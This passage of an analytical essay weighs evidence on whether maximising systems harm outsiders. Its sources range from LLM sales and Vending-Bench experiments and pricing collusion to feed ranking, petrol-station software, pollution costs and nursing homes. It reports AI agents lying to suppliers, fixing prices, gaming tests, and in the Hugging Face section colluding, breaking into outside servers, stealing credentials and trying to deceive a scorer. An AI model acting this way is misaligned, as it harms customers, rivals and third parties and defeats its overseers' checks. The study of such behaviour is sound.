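| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
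| Disinformation in posts | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |

The relative rises (in brackets) sound much worse than the absolute ones. A 57% rise in misrepresentation means Qwen misled buyers in about 15 of 1,024 pitches instead of 9. The largest change was in Qwen's posts, where the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49. For Llama, that number fell from about 80 to 57, even though training made its posts more popular.

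Some of these categories are also poor measures of harm. The judge counted a speech or post as disinformation if it contained a number not in the source, such as a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. The rule would miss a harmful lie that contained no numbers. The populism category covered charged phrases such as "take back", which were common before training and may not hurt anybody.

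El and Zou checked the judge against their own labels and agreed with it on 18 of 20 examples for misrepresentation and 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement. This check is too small to show whether the judge is accurate enough to detect a change of half a percentage point when it flags only one or two pitches in a hundred.

Dishonesty and success were only loosely linked, although the title suggests that the models traded one for the other. Qwen's pitches became more misleading, but they beat the untrained model's pitches only 50.1% of the time after rejection fine-tuning and 50.5% after text feedback. El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The Llama model with the 6.3-point gain in sales had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation.

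What a model learns depends on what its audience rewards. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Misrepresentation rose again, by an average of 18.0%, as did populism, by 19.3%. But disinformation in speeches did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%.

El and Zou also asked people to choose between pitches from Llama before and after training with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the result with simulated buyers. This is good evidence that the training made the pitches more persuasive, although only 38 people took part and none spent any money. It doesn't show that anyone was worse off. Buyers would be worse off overall only if they lost more from the extra misleading pitches than they gained from everything else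 they bought.

Buyers in the experiment also never find out that they were lied to. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. A real customer could return the case and leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that feedback from real users might discourage fabrication. Suppliers of AI models can also refuse to train them for certain tasks. OpenAI's system rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o mini on the election task, but it let them train the model to sell products and attract likes.

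### When two goals become one

A model given several goals might still behave as though it had only one. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) tested this with four simple tasks, running ten trials of each task per model. In each trial, a language model chose one or two numbers at every step for 100 steps and could see its earlier choices and their results.

Both models usually did well on the easiest task, which was to keep one quantity near a target. The quantity fell by an average of 1 per step, and the model chose how much to add. Each unit it added earned 1 point, but if the quantity was more than 10 units above or below the target, the model lost 10 points per step for every unit of difference, including the first 10. An unneeded unit could therefore earn the model 1 point once and lose it 10 points at every later step.

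The models did much worse when they had to control two such quantities at once, even though neither affected the other. Typically, a model managed both for a while, then began to push one far above its target. Sometimes it also stopped correcting the other. One model began adding more at each step than at the last, although an average of about 1 unit per step was enough.

Another task had no upper limit. The model could add up to 10 units per step to two totals, which began at 110 and 120. Each extra unit was worth less as a total grew, and there was a penalty for letting the totals drift apart. Before any penalty, keeping the totals equal over 100 steps would earn about 337 points, while adding everything to the total that began at 110 would earn about 232. By the end, the second strategy would also lose nearly 500 points per step for the imbalance. Both models tested still often concentrated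 on one total. An explicit hint to balance the two improved the results a lot but did not prevent every failure.

The remaining task was to harvest a resource that grew back, much like Clark's herd of animals. A model that always left about 14 units could take 5 or 6 per step indefinitely, whereas one that took everything would get only 1. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that one model harvested too little and the other too much, but even the second did not exhaust the resource.

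In some trials, the models succeeded for all 100 steps, so the failures were not inevitable and do not show that the models were unable to understand the tasks. They also differ from the failures in theorems about incomplete objectives, because the designers of these tasks left nothing out of the objective. The models could see every penalty and kept going while their scores got worse.

A later version of *BioBlue* hypothesises that models increasingly copy the pattern of their recent actions instead of following their instructions. For example, a model that has added 5, 6 and 7 might then add 8. It is unclear why this would happen only when there are several goals.

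The version from February 2026 still covered only Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified the patterns by reading the logs, not with an automatic test. Their results are evidence that some models drift towards a single goal, but the experiments involved nobody else who could be harmed. In a comment on the post, Pihlakas described the conflict as between one objective and the others, not between the agent and other people.

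### Running a vending machine

Newer models can pursue one goal for much longer, and a business simulation includes others whom they could mistreat. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually made a profit, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. In one run, Sonnet failed to stock the machine and announced that it was closing the business. When the daily fees continued, it sent an emergency email about unauthorised charges.

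Andon Labs later made its Vending-Bench test more realistic. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* summary, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and has to cope with difficult suppliers and delayed deliveries. It starts with $500, and its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In a version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

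Andon Labs told the models to do whatever it took to maximise their balance. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, earned far more than earlier models, partly by cheating. According to the unofficial site Claude World, it refused refunds for faulty goods and counted the hundreds of dollars it saved as a success. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought exclusively from them, and got a 40% discount. In the Arena, it recruited all three of its rivals into a cartel. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that the model sent its competitors to expensive suppliers.

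Later models did not behave steadily worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.7 and a model called Mythos Preview also deceived people and sought power over rivals, whereas Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. Opus 4.8 also earned less, but honesty may not be the reason. At its highest effort setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often.

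The next model, Claude Fable 5, returned to the old tactics. It made up a lower offer from a competing distributor and planned to make a rival depend on it for supplies. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs in Andon Labs' other business simulations.

In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 set a record on a vending test with an average balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Days earlier, according to TechFeed, Anthropic had announced that the model had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both could be true, since a model that is honest in most settings may still lie when its instructions reward only money.

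The record came from runs without competitors, although some news reports attribute it to the Arena. In the Arena, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This was dishonest towards the other sellers but good for customers, who could buy more cheaply.

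None of this establishes net harm to others, because the test measures only the seller's balance. Suppose 1,000 customers each value a drink at 50 cents more than they pay, and the seller refuses 20 of them a $3 refund. In total, customers are still $440 better off than they would be without the machine, but $60 worse off than they would be with an honest seller. The supplier who gave a discount because of a lie has also lost money.

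The instruction is also extreme. Many people told to do whatever it took to win a business game would bluff suppliers and exploit rivals, knowing that no real person would suffer. To better test whether maximising causes the cheating, researchers could give the same model a modest target, such as ending the year with $2,000, and compare its behaviour under the two instructions. Varying what the model is told about the customers would also help.

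*Beyond the greenwash* (2026) makes a similar distinction for decisions that affect the environment. A model that protects living things in a simple moral dilemma may choose differently when it has a quota to meet or is told that only one number matters. Good behaviour under ordinary instructions is therefore weak evidence about behaviour under pressure, and vice versa.

### Keeping prices high without a deal

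The models in the Arena arranged cartels by email, but much simpler programs can keep prices high without communicating. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program started with no information about the market and learned by trial and error which prices earned the most. It had a record of the previous round's prices, and its objective included future profits.

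Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Two pricing programs typically gained between 70% and 90% of the extra profit that a single seller would make compared with full competition. The share was lower with more competitors. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The programs had learned a version of the strategy that sustains cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and customers paid higher prices as a result.

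In the market from the economic examples, where buyers will pay 100 − Q and each unit costs 20, a score of 80% would raise the price from 20 to about 42 and reduce buyers' gain from 3,200 to about 1,676. Without pollution, buyers would still be better off than if nobody sold the good. With damage of 30 per unit, everyone except the sellers would lose about 61 in total, compared with a gain of 800 under competition.

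The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. At one price change a day, 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years, though a firm could train its program in a simulation first. The programs also may not have been colluding. Abada and Lambin (2023) argued in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Behavior Be Avoided?* that such programs may settle on high prices because they stop experimenting too soon. If so, better learning could bring prices down.

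In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Each received past prices and profits and could leave notes for itself. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Without long training in pricing, both soon charged more than they would have under competition. Their notes suggested that they avoided price cuts that might start a price war.

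The models charged more when the prompt told them not to do anything that would undermine profitability than when it encouraged them to try many strategies and reminded them that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. Real pricing software faces more varied rivals and customers, so we can't use these figures to estimate how much it raises prices in shops. But the results show that a firm could end up colluding without telling its software to, and that two prompts with the same objective can lead to different prices for customers.

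## AI systems in use: feeds, pricing software and agents

Outside the laboratory, people most often cite the social media feed as an example of a harmful maximiser. A ranking program predicts how likely a user is to respond to each post and puts the most promising posts near the top. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in April 2023, Twitter's program predicted ten kinds of response, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Companies use these responses, known as *engagement*, as a proxy for what users want. Critics worry that hostile posts attract engagement, and that a feed that maximises it will therefore set people against each other.

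### What engagement ranking promotes

Milli and colleagues tested this in February 2023 with 806 American Twitter users. They collected the first ten tweets that the ranking program would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order.

The ranked tweets were angrier, more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents than those in the chronological feed. Hostility was 0.24 standard deviations higher, enough to move a tweet from the middle of the chronological feed to about its 59th percentile if the ratings follow a bell curve. Among political tweets, anger was 0.75 standard deviations higher, equivalent to about the 77th percentile. Users also said the ranked tweets made them feel worse about their opponents.

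Milli and colleagues showed users tweets and asked whether they wanted to see more like each one. Users slightly preferred the ranked selection overall, but rated its political tweets lower than those in the chronological selection. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. Engagement therefore seems to be a poor proxy for what people say they want, at least for politics.

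A better proxy for users' wishes might do little for other people. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets for each user by how much the user wanted to see them. The new selection was less angry and hostile, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility without showing users more from their own side. The selected tweets were rated just as highly, since the tie-break applied only to tweets that users wanted equally.

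### Whether feeds change attitudes

Seeing hostile posts does not necessarily make people more hostile. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave some users a chronological feed for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, so a chronological feed is not a harmless baseline. The chronological feed had no detectable effect on *affective polarisation*, the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one. Parallel experiments that removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources also found no effect.

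Turning off a ranking program may not undo its effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 users of X (formerly Twitter) to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events, by about 0.12 standard deviations. About 12% of them followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Users who switched the other way did not change their opinions, probably because they kept following the accounts that the ranked feed had introduced to them.

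This is good evidence that a feed can influence opinions, but whether a shift to the right is harmful depends on one's politics. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or well-being. The shift may also have little to do with maximising engagement, because a platform's owner can build other aims into the ranking.

Two experiments that changed what the ranked feed promoted did affect polarisation. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed several kinds of hostility to opponents or to democratic norms. For a week, they moved these posts down in some users' feeds and added more of them to other users' feeds. On a scale of warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees, seeing fewer of these posts raised users' ratings by about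 2 degrees, and seeing more lowered them by about 2.5 degrees. The experiments also changed how much anger and sadness users reported while scrolling, but these changes were no longer detectable afterwards.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings of posts on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. Some promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, or that people in both parties would probably value. Another inserted news from credible sources. Together, they reduced an index of polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. Users also reported slightly more bad experiences. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

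| Experiment | Change to the feed | People | Feelings towards the other party | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked to chronological | Over 20,000 on Facebook, similar on Instagram | No detectable change | Fell substantially |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological to ranked | 1,206 | No detectable change | Rose |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked to chronological | 3,759 | No detectable change | No clear change |
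| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | 727 | 2.1 degrees warmer | No clear change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts | 529 | 2.5 degrees colder | No clear change |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | 9,386 | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees narrower | Fell on Facebook and Reddit, rose on X |

The people in each row include the comparison group, and the figures for the 2020 experiment come from the journalist Mathew Ingram.

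The last column matters most for whether the harm is inevitable. In the six-month experiment, time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. If a less divisive feed changes engagement so little, even a company that cares only about engagement could adopt one. But it would have no strong reason to do so unless users, advertisers or the law gave it one.

Researchers also disagree about how strongly engagement favours hostility. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts did no better than moderate ones. That would lead an engagement maximiser to promote political posts in general. But Stray and colleagues cite another field experiment in which toxic posts did attract more engagement.

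### What short experiments can miss

All these experiments changed individuals' feeds but not the society around them. Suppose ranked feeds have made everybody in a country 10 degrees colder towards the other party. Of this, 1 degree comes from the posts people see, and 9 come from politicians and journalists who have become more aggressive because aggression spreads well on ranked feeds. If researchers give 20,000 people a chronological feed, they can detect at most the 1 degree, because the politicians and journalists remain just as aggressive and their posts fill the chronological feed too.

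The length of an experiment and the month in which it takes place may also affect the result. The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) points out that participants in the 2020 experiments answered the questions about polarisation while the experiments were still running. In its description of the experiment that Gauthier and colleagues ran on X, the University of St.Gallen suggests that political identities may take much longer to change than opinions on current issues. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used a model to estimate what would happen if users switched to a chronological feed. In the estimates, engagement rose in about a third of the months and fell in the rest.

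These are reasons to be uncertain, but they are not evidence of harm. In the example, the researchers would also find 1 degree if ranked feeds had no effect on politicians or had made them friendlier. Stray and colleagues expect a larger reduction in polarisation if platforms adopt their rankings for everyone, because people would then have a reason to write less divisive posts. That is plausible, but researchers would need to compare whole communities with different rankings over several years to test it.

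### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Pricing software gives clearer evidence of who loses, because researchers can measure the loss in cents per litre. Software that learns which prices earn the most became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, tracked how often each station changed its prices, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. If at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks, they concluded that the station had probably adopted the software. About 30% of stations met this test, most in mid-2017.

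Comparing these stations directly with the others could be misleading. A station might buy the software when it gets a better manager, for instance, and the manager might raise profits even without it. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign of whether head office supported the change, because a decision at head office should have little to do with who manages a particular station.

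On average, adoption raised a station's margin, the difference between its retail price and the wholesale price, by 0.8 cents a litre, or about 9%. But the effect depended on local competition:

| Stations in the postcode | Which adopted | Change in average margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | The only station | No significant change |
| Two | One of them | No change |
| Two | Both | Up 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38% |

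A station with no local rivals gained little from pricing software because it had no competition to soften. Its highest prices fell somewhat, which benefited drivers. In markets with two stations, margins began to rise about a year after both adopted the software. Each station also became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the strategy that pricing programs learned in the laboratory.

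Later versions of the study changed some of the figures. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, describe a test that identifies adopters by four patterns, including responses to oil prices and the weather. By that test, only about 20% of stations had adopted the pricing software, and adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. In the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) still found the main pattern, which was that where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software.

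In the 2021 draft, average prices rose by 4 cents a litre where a market had two stations and both adopted the pricing software, so drivers paid €2 more to fill a 50-litre tank. Higher prices also reduce pollution a little by discouraging some driving. Leaving that aside, people other than the stations' owners were worse off than if the same stations had set prices the old way, though still much better off than if there had been no petrol stations at all.

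The stations presumably wanted profit before 2017 too, so the harm came from pursuing it more effectively in markets with few competitors. A rule meant to help drivers find the cheapest petrol may have contributed to the harm. Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change immediately, and pricing software can use these reports to track rivals. Clark and Ershov note that in most countries a firm that adopts pricing software on its own does not break competition law, even if prices rise as a result. They suggest that regulators test such programs in simulated markets and look for ones that punish price cuts.

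### The attack on Hugging Face

The software at the petrol stations did what its owners wanted, but in July 2026 AI agents harmed outsiders by doing something their developer had not wanted. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could attack software. Each task gave an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent had to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

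OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It also found that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. While the attack was under way, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

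The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They copied some private test data into a public dataset. One agent also took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. These outsiders had no part in the test and nothing to gain from it. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, but OpenAI says this did not affect its customers' data.

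METR concluded that the agents seemed to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, whereas the programmer Simon Willison (2026) had written in July that the model did it to cheat by stealing the answers. Within hours of making contact with each other, the agents had found a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks. But they assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for a way to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

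METR's account has limits. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove confidential information from their report, though METR says the removals did not matter to its conclusions except where noted. The investigators also relied heavily on AI systems to read the huge record, and they describe those systems as often unreliable. OpenAI still describes the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test in ways its designers had not intended.

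This did not require an unbounded objective. The agents only had to pass each task, but they could not pass the impossible ones legitimately. Even when they had a correct flag, they kept working in case it did not count, like Bostrom's machine that keeps checking its paperclips. OpenAI also reports that some agents began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group later, which is roughly what one would expect from arguments about instrumental convergence.

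However, the agents did not all behave like single-minded maximisers. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Others refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical, and a few even tried to stop the transfer of private data. Their training, whatever it rewarded, had not given every agent one simple goal to pursue regardless of the consequences.

Poor containment made the harm possible. OpenAI had not applied its usual safeguards to these tests, and although some staff had seen agents using an unauthorised message board in late May, the response was inadequate. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a test after the incident, it found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's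 usual instructions and supporting software. OpenAI was testing its own safeguards, but if the result is even roughly right, the same kind of task need not lead to an attack.

Missing safeguards let the agents reach outsiders, but maximising a score probably helped to create their tendency to try to get out. OpenAI found that attempts to look for hidden files and test the limits of tools became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training then rewarded this behaviour. OpenAI has since strengthened the isolation of its test systems. It has also begun to change what it rewards, so that a model can earn credit for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, which makes attacking anyone much less useful for earning a high score.

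## What firms cost and benefit others: the measurements

German drivers' losses from pricing software showed up in the price of petrol, but most harm to outsiders has no market price. To tell whether a real industry does net harm to others, someone has to put a value on the damage.

### Air pollution by industry

Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011), in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, estimated what each American industry's air pollution cost in 2002. They used a computer model of how pollution spreads, how many people breathe it, and what it does to health, crops, timber, buildings and views. They ran the model with actual emissions, then ran it again with one more ton of one pollutant from one source, and took the increase in total damage as the price of that ton. They repeated this for six pollutants at 10,000 sources and multiplied each price by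 the tons emitted.

Early deaths account for most of the damage, so the results depend heavily on the value assigned to a life. Muller and colleagues used $6 million for an average worker, a figure from studies of how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. They assigned lower values to older people's lives because they have fewer years left.

The total came to $184 billion. Muller and colleagues compared each industry's damage with its *value added*, which is the value of what it sells minus the materials and services it buys from other businesses. Value added pays for wages and profits. In seven of the 820 industries, the damage was clearly greater:

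| Industry | Damage, $ billion | Damage / value added | With a life worth $2 million | With $6 million at every age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning solid waste | 4.9 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 16.8 |
| Oil-fired power | 1.8 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 13.1 |
| Sewage treatment | 2.1 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 12.1 |
| Coal-fired power | 53.4 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Stone quarrying | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Marinas | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
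| Other petroleum and coal products | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 3.3 |

Damage exceeded value added in only three industries under the lower value of life, but in at least twelve when life was valued the same at every age. The order of the industries hardly changed. For manufacturing as a whole, damage was about 1% of value added.

Whether the ratio is above or below 1 does not settle whether an industry does net harm to others. Value added includes the owners' profit, which is not a gain to others, and wages that workers might have earned elsewhere. It leaves out whatever the goods are worth to buyers beyond their price. Suppose an industry adds 100 in value, of which 70 is wages, and does 60 of damage. If its workers could have earned 65 elsewhere, they gain 5. Others, including the workers, are then 25 better off overall if buyers gain 80, but 15 worse off if buyers gain only 40.

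We can attempt a rough version of this sum for coal power. Each kilowatt-hour did 2.8 cents of damage, or 3.6 cents with a modest allowance for climate change. Households in states that relied mainly on coal paid about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Leaving wages aside, others gained if a kilowatt-hour was worth more on average to the people who used it than the 9.6 cents of price and damage combined, which seems likely if the alternative was no electricity. But the alternative might have been gas, which did about 0.6 cents of damage. In that case, coal did 3 cents more damage, and others lost unless it also saved buyers at least that much.

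Muller and colleagues think the rules were too weak, but they do not conclude that the country would be better off without these industries. An efficient limit on sulphur dioxide, the main pollutant from coal plants, would have reduced the damage by about $30 billion a year.

People and organisations that aren't seeking profit can also pollute heavily. Local governments run most American sewage plants, whose benefits to rivers and public health aren't counted in value added. Household cars, small trucks, and fuel burned in homes did a further $54 billion of damage, about as much as all the coal-fired power stations. Drivers and power companies have different aims, but neither group pays for the damage its exhaust does to other people's lungs.

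Stanford University's *How much does air pollution cost us* reports a much higher estimate of total damage, $790 billion for 2014, or about 5% of national output. This is over four times the earlier estimate of $184 billion for 2002, but the studies used different methods, so the difference doesn't show that damage quadrupled. *Toward the Measurement of Net Economic Welfare* puts the damage in 2002 at $480 billion and finds that it had fallen to $350 billion by 2008. *Fine particulate matter damages and value added in the US economy* (Tschofen, Azevedo and Muller, 2019), the source of the 2014 estimate, finds that damage fell by more than 20% between 2008 and 2014.

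### Carbon and company profits

A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is released, so economists can use one price for all of it, the *social cost of carbon*. *Mandatory Disclosure Would Reveal Corporate Carbon Damages* (Greenstone, Leuz and Breuer, 2023) multiplied this price by the direct emissions of about 15,000 listed companies. At $190 a ton, the damage averaged 44% of operating profit. A few heavy polluters push up the average, and the median was 3.6%, according to the University of Mannheim (2023).

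These percentages are proportional to the price of carbon. At $51 a ton, which the Obama administration used, the average would be about 12% of profit. At $250, it would be about 58%. Much of the disagreement about the price is over the discount rate, which matters because most of the damage will happen far in the future.

The carbon price can also change the conclusion about coal power. Muller and colleagues used a price equivalent to $7.40 per ton of carbon dioxide. At $190, the carbon from coal would do about 20 cents of damage per kilowatt-hour, or well over 10 cents after adjusting for inflation, which is more than households paid for the electricity.

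Comparing damage with profit shows whether a company could afford to pay for its emissions, but not whether it does net harm, because the comparison leaves out what buyers gain. Existing data also cannot show how to divide responsibility for the damage between firms and their customers, according to Greenstone and colleagues. The economist Paul Romer illustrated this to the Associated Press (2023) with his move from New York to Boston. The moving company's emissions count as corporate damage, but those from the books he took himself do not. If the company closed because of these figures, he would drive everything himself, and total emissions would not change.

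The estimates cover only direct emissions, so an oil company's figure leaves out the petrol that drivers burn. Most companies do not report their emissions, so a data firm estimated most of the figures. The researchers' later summary, *What might disclosure rules reveal about corporate carbon damages?* (2025), gives the average for American companies as 18.5% of profit in one place and 25.7% in another.

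Comparing companies within an industry is a better way to judge whether the pursuit of profit has to pollute this much. Among diesel railways, carbon damage was about 15% of profit at the cleaner companies and 31% at the dirtier ones. Greenstone and colleagues calculate that if every company above its industry's median came down to the median, direct emissions would fall by 70%. They hope compulsory disclosure would put pressure on the worst polluters. The US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed such a rule in 2022 and adopted a weaker one in 2024, but stopped defending it in court in 2025.

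### How much innovators keep

Firms also create benefits that they cannot charge for. When a company finds a cheaper way to make steel, its rivals eventually copy the method and competition lowers the price. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that firms kept only a tiny fraction of the value of the new technology they introduced between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the benefit went to consumers.

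*Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), puts innovators' share of the gains from innovation at about 2.2%. Nordhaus estimated that they capture about 7% at first and less over time. At 2.2%, everyone else gains about $44 for every $1 an innovator earns from a new product.

Investors have sometimes expected innovators to keep far more. Nordhaus calculated that the rise in the value of technology companies between 1995 and 2000 would have made sense if they could keep 90% of the gains from rapid progress, leaving 10% to others. Even firms that want to keep as much as possible leave a great deal to others when rivals can copy them.

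These gains are not directly comparable with the carbon damage, because Nordhaus measured only the profits from innovation, whereas Greenstone and colleagues used all operating profit. The average also combines useful inventions with harmful ones. If a new pesticide raises harvests but poisons a river, productivity statistics include the larger harvest but usually omit the damage to the river.

Even together, these accounts leave out a lot. Muller and colleagues did not count noise or the pollution of water and soil. Neither the air pollution figures nor the carbon figures include losses from deception, price-fixing or injuries at work. Both sets of figures also cover firms under existing laws, so we can't learn from them how the same firms would behave with fewer rules or with owners who cared less about profit.

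### Private equity in nursing homes

Changes of ownership are better evidence of the effect of pursuing profit. Private-equity firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and usually try to sell them at a profit within a few years. A company they buy is therefore under more pressure to make money, but it starts with the same buildings, staff and customers. According to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021), private-equity firms owned less than 1% of American skilled nursing facilities in 2005 and 9% in 2015.

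*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021, revised 2023) covers about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes between 2000 and 2017, including 1,674 that private-equity firms bought. It compares how death rates changed at those homes and at the others, using data on 4.2 million patients on short stays paid for by Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people.

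This comparison alone would be misleading, because homes admitted healthier patients after a purchase. Gupta and colleagues therefore used the distance from patients' homes to a private-equity home. Patients tend to choose a nearby home, and that distance should have little to do with how ill they are.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients who live near a private-equity home go there, compared with 200 of 1,000 who live further away. If the two groups are equally ill but 8 more people die in the group living nearby, those 8 deaths come from the 400 extra admissions. Going to the private-equity home therefore raises a patient's risk of death by 2 percentage points.

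Using this method, Gupta and colleagues found that going to a private-equity home increased deaths during the stay and the next 90 days by 11%. The simpler comparison gave an increase of only 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%, which implies that about 15 in 100 patients normally died in this period. An 11% increase therefore means one or two more deaths per hundred patients. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, estimated a 10% increase, or 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years.

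Changes in care help explain the deaths. Nursing assistants, who help patients move and keep them clean, worked 3% fewer hours per patient per day. The homes employed more registered nurses, who do more of the medical work, and seem to have maintained care for the sickest patients. Patients at lower risk fared worse. The homes also kept these patients longer, which brought in more money from Medicare.

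The homes' reported net income did not rise, but their interest payments more than tripled. They also paid more in rent and in fees to their new owners. Private-equity firms can therefore make money from a home that reports no extra profit. Medicare's bill per stay was 8% higher by the distance-based method, so taxpayers as well as patients were worse off than under the previous owners. The former owners gained the difference between the sale price and what the homes were worth to them.

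The evidence is strong but not conclusive. The researchers could adjust for lasting differences between homes, but private-equity firms may have chosen homes that were about to change anyway. This is less likely because death rates at these homes were not rising before the purchases. Gupta and colleagues also cite a study of five chains in Ohio that found little decline in quality, and two studies that found private-equity homes did as well as others or better during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some patients in their own study seem to have benefited slightly.

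All the homes in the study were run for profit, so the extra deaths came from a change in how owners pursued profit, not simply from having a profit motive. Another study that Gupta and colleagues cite found that private-equity ownership increased the availability of nurses in nursing homes that faced strong competition but reduced it in others.

### The same kind of owner in restaurants

Restaurants owned by private-equity firms became cleaner and safer. *The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts* (Bernstein and Sheen, 2014) examined every surprise health inspection of a restaurant in Florida from 2002 to 2012. During that time, private-equity firms bought 94 chains with about 3,700 restaurants in the state. Inspectors check 58 practices, such as whether staff store food at a safe temperature.

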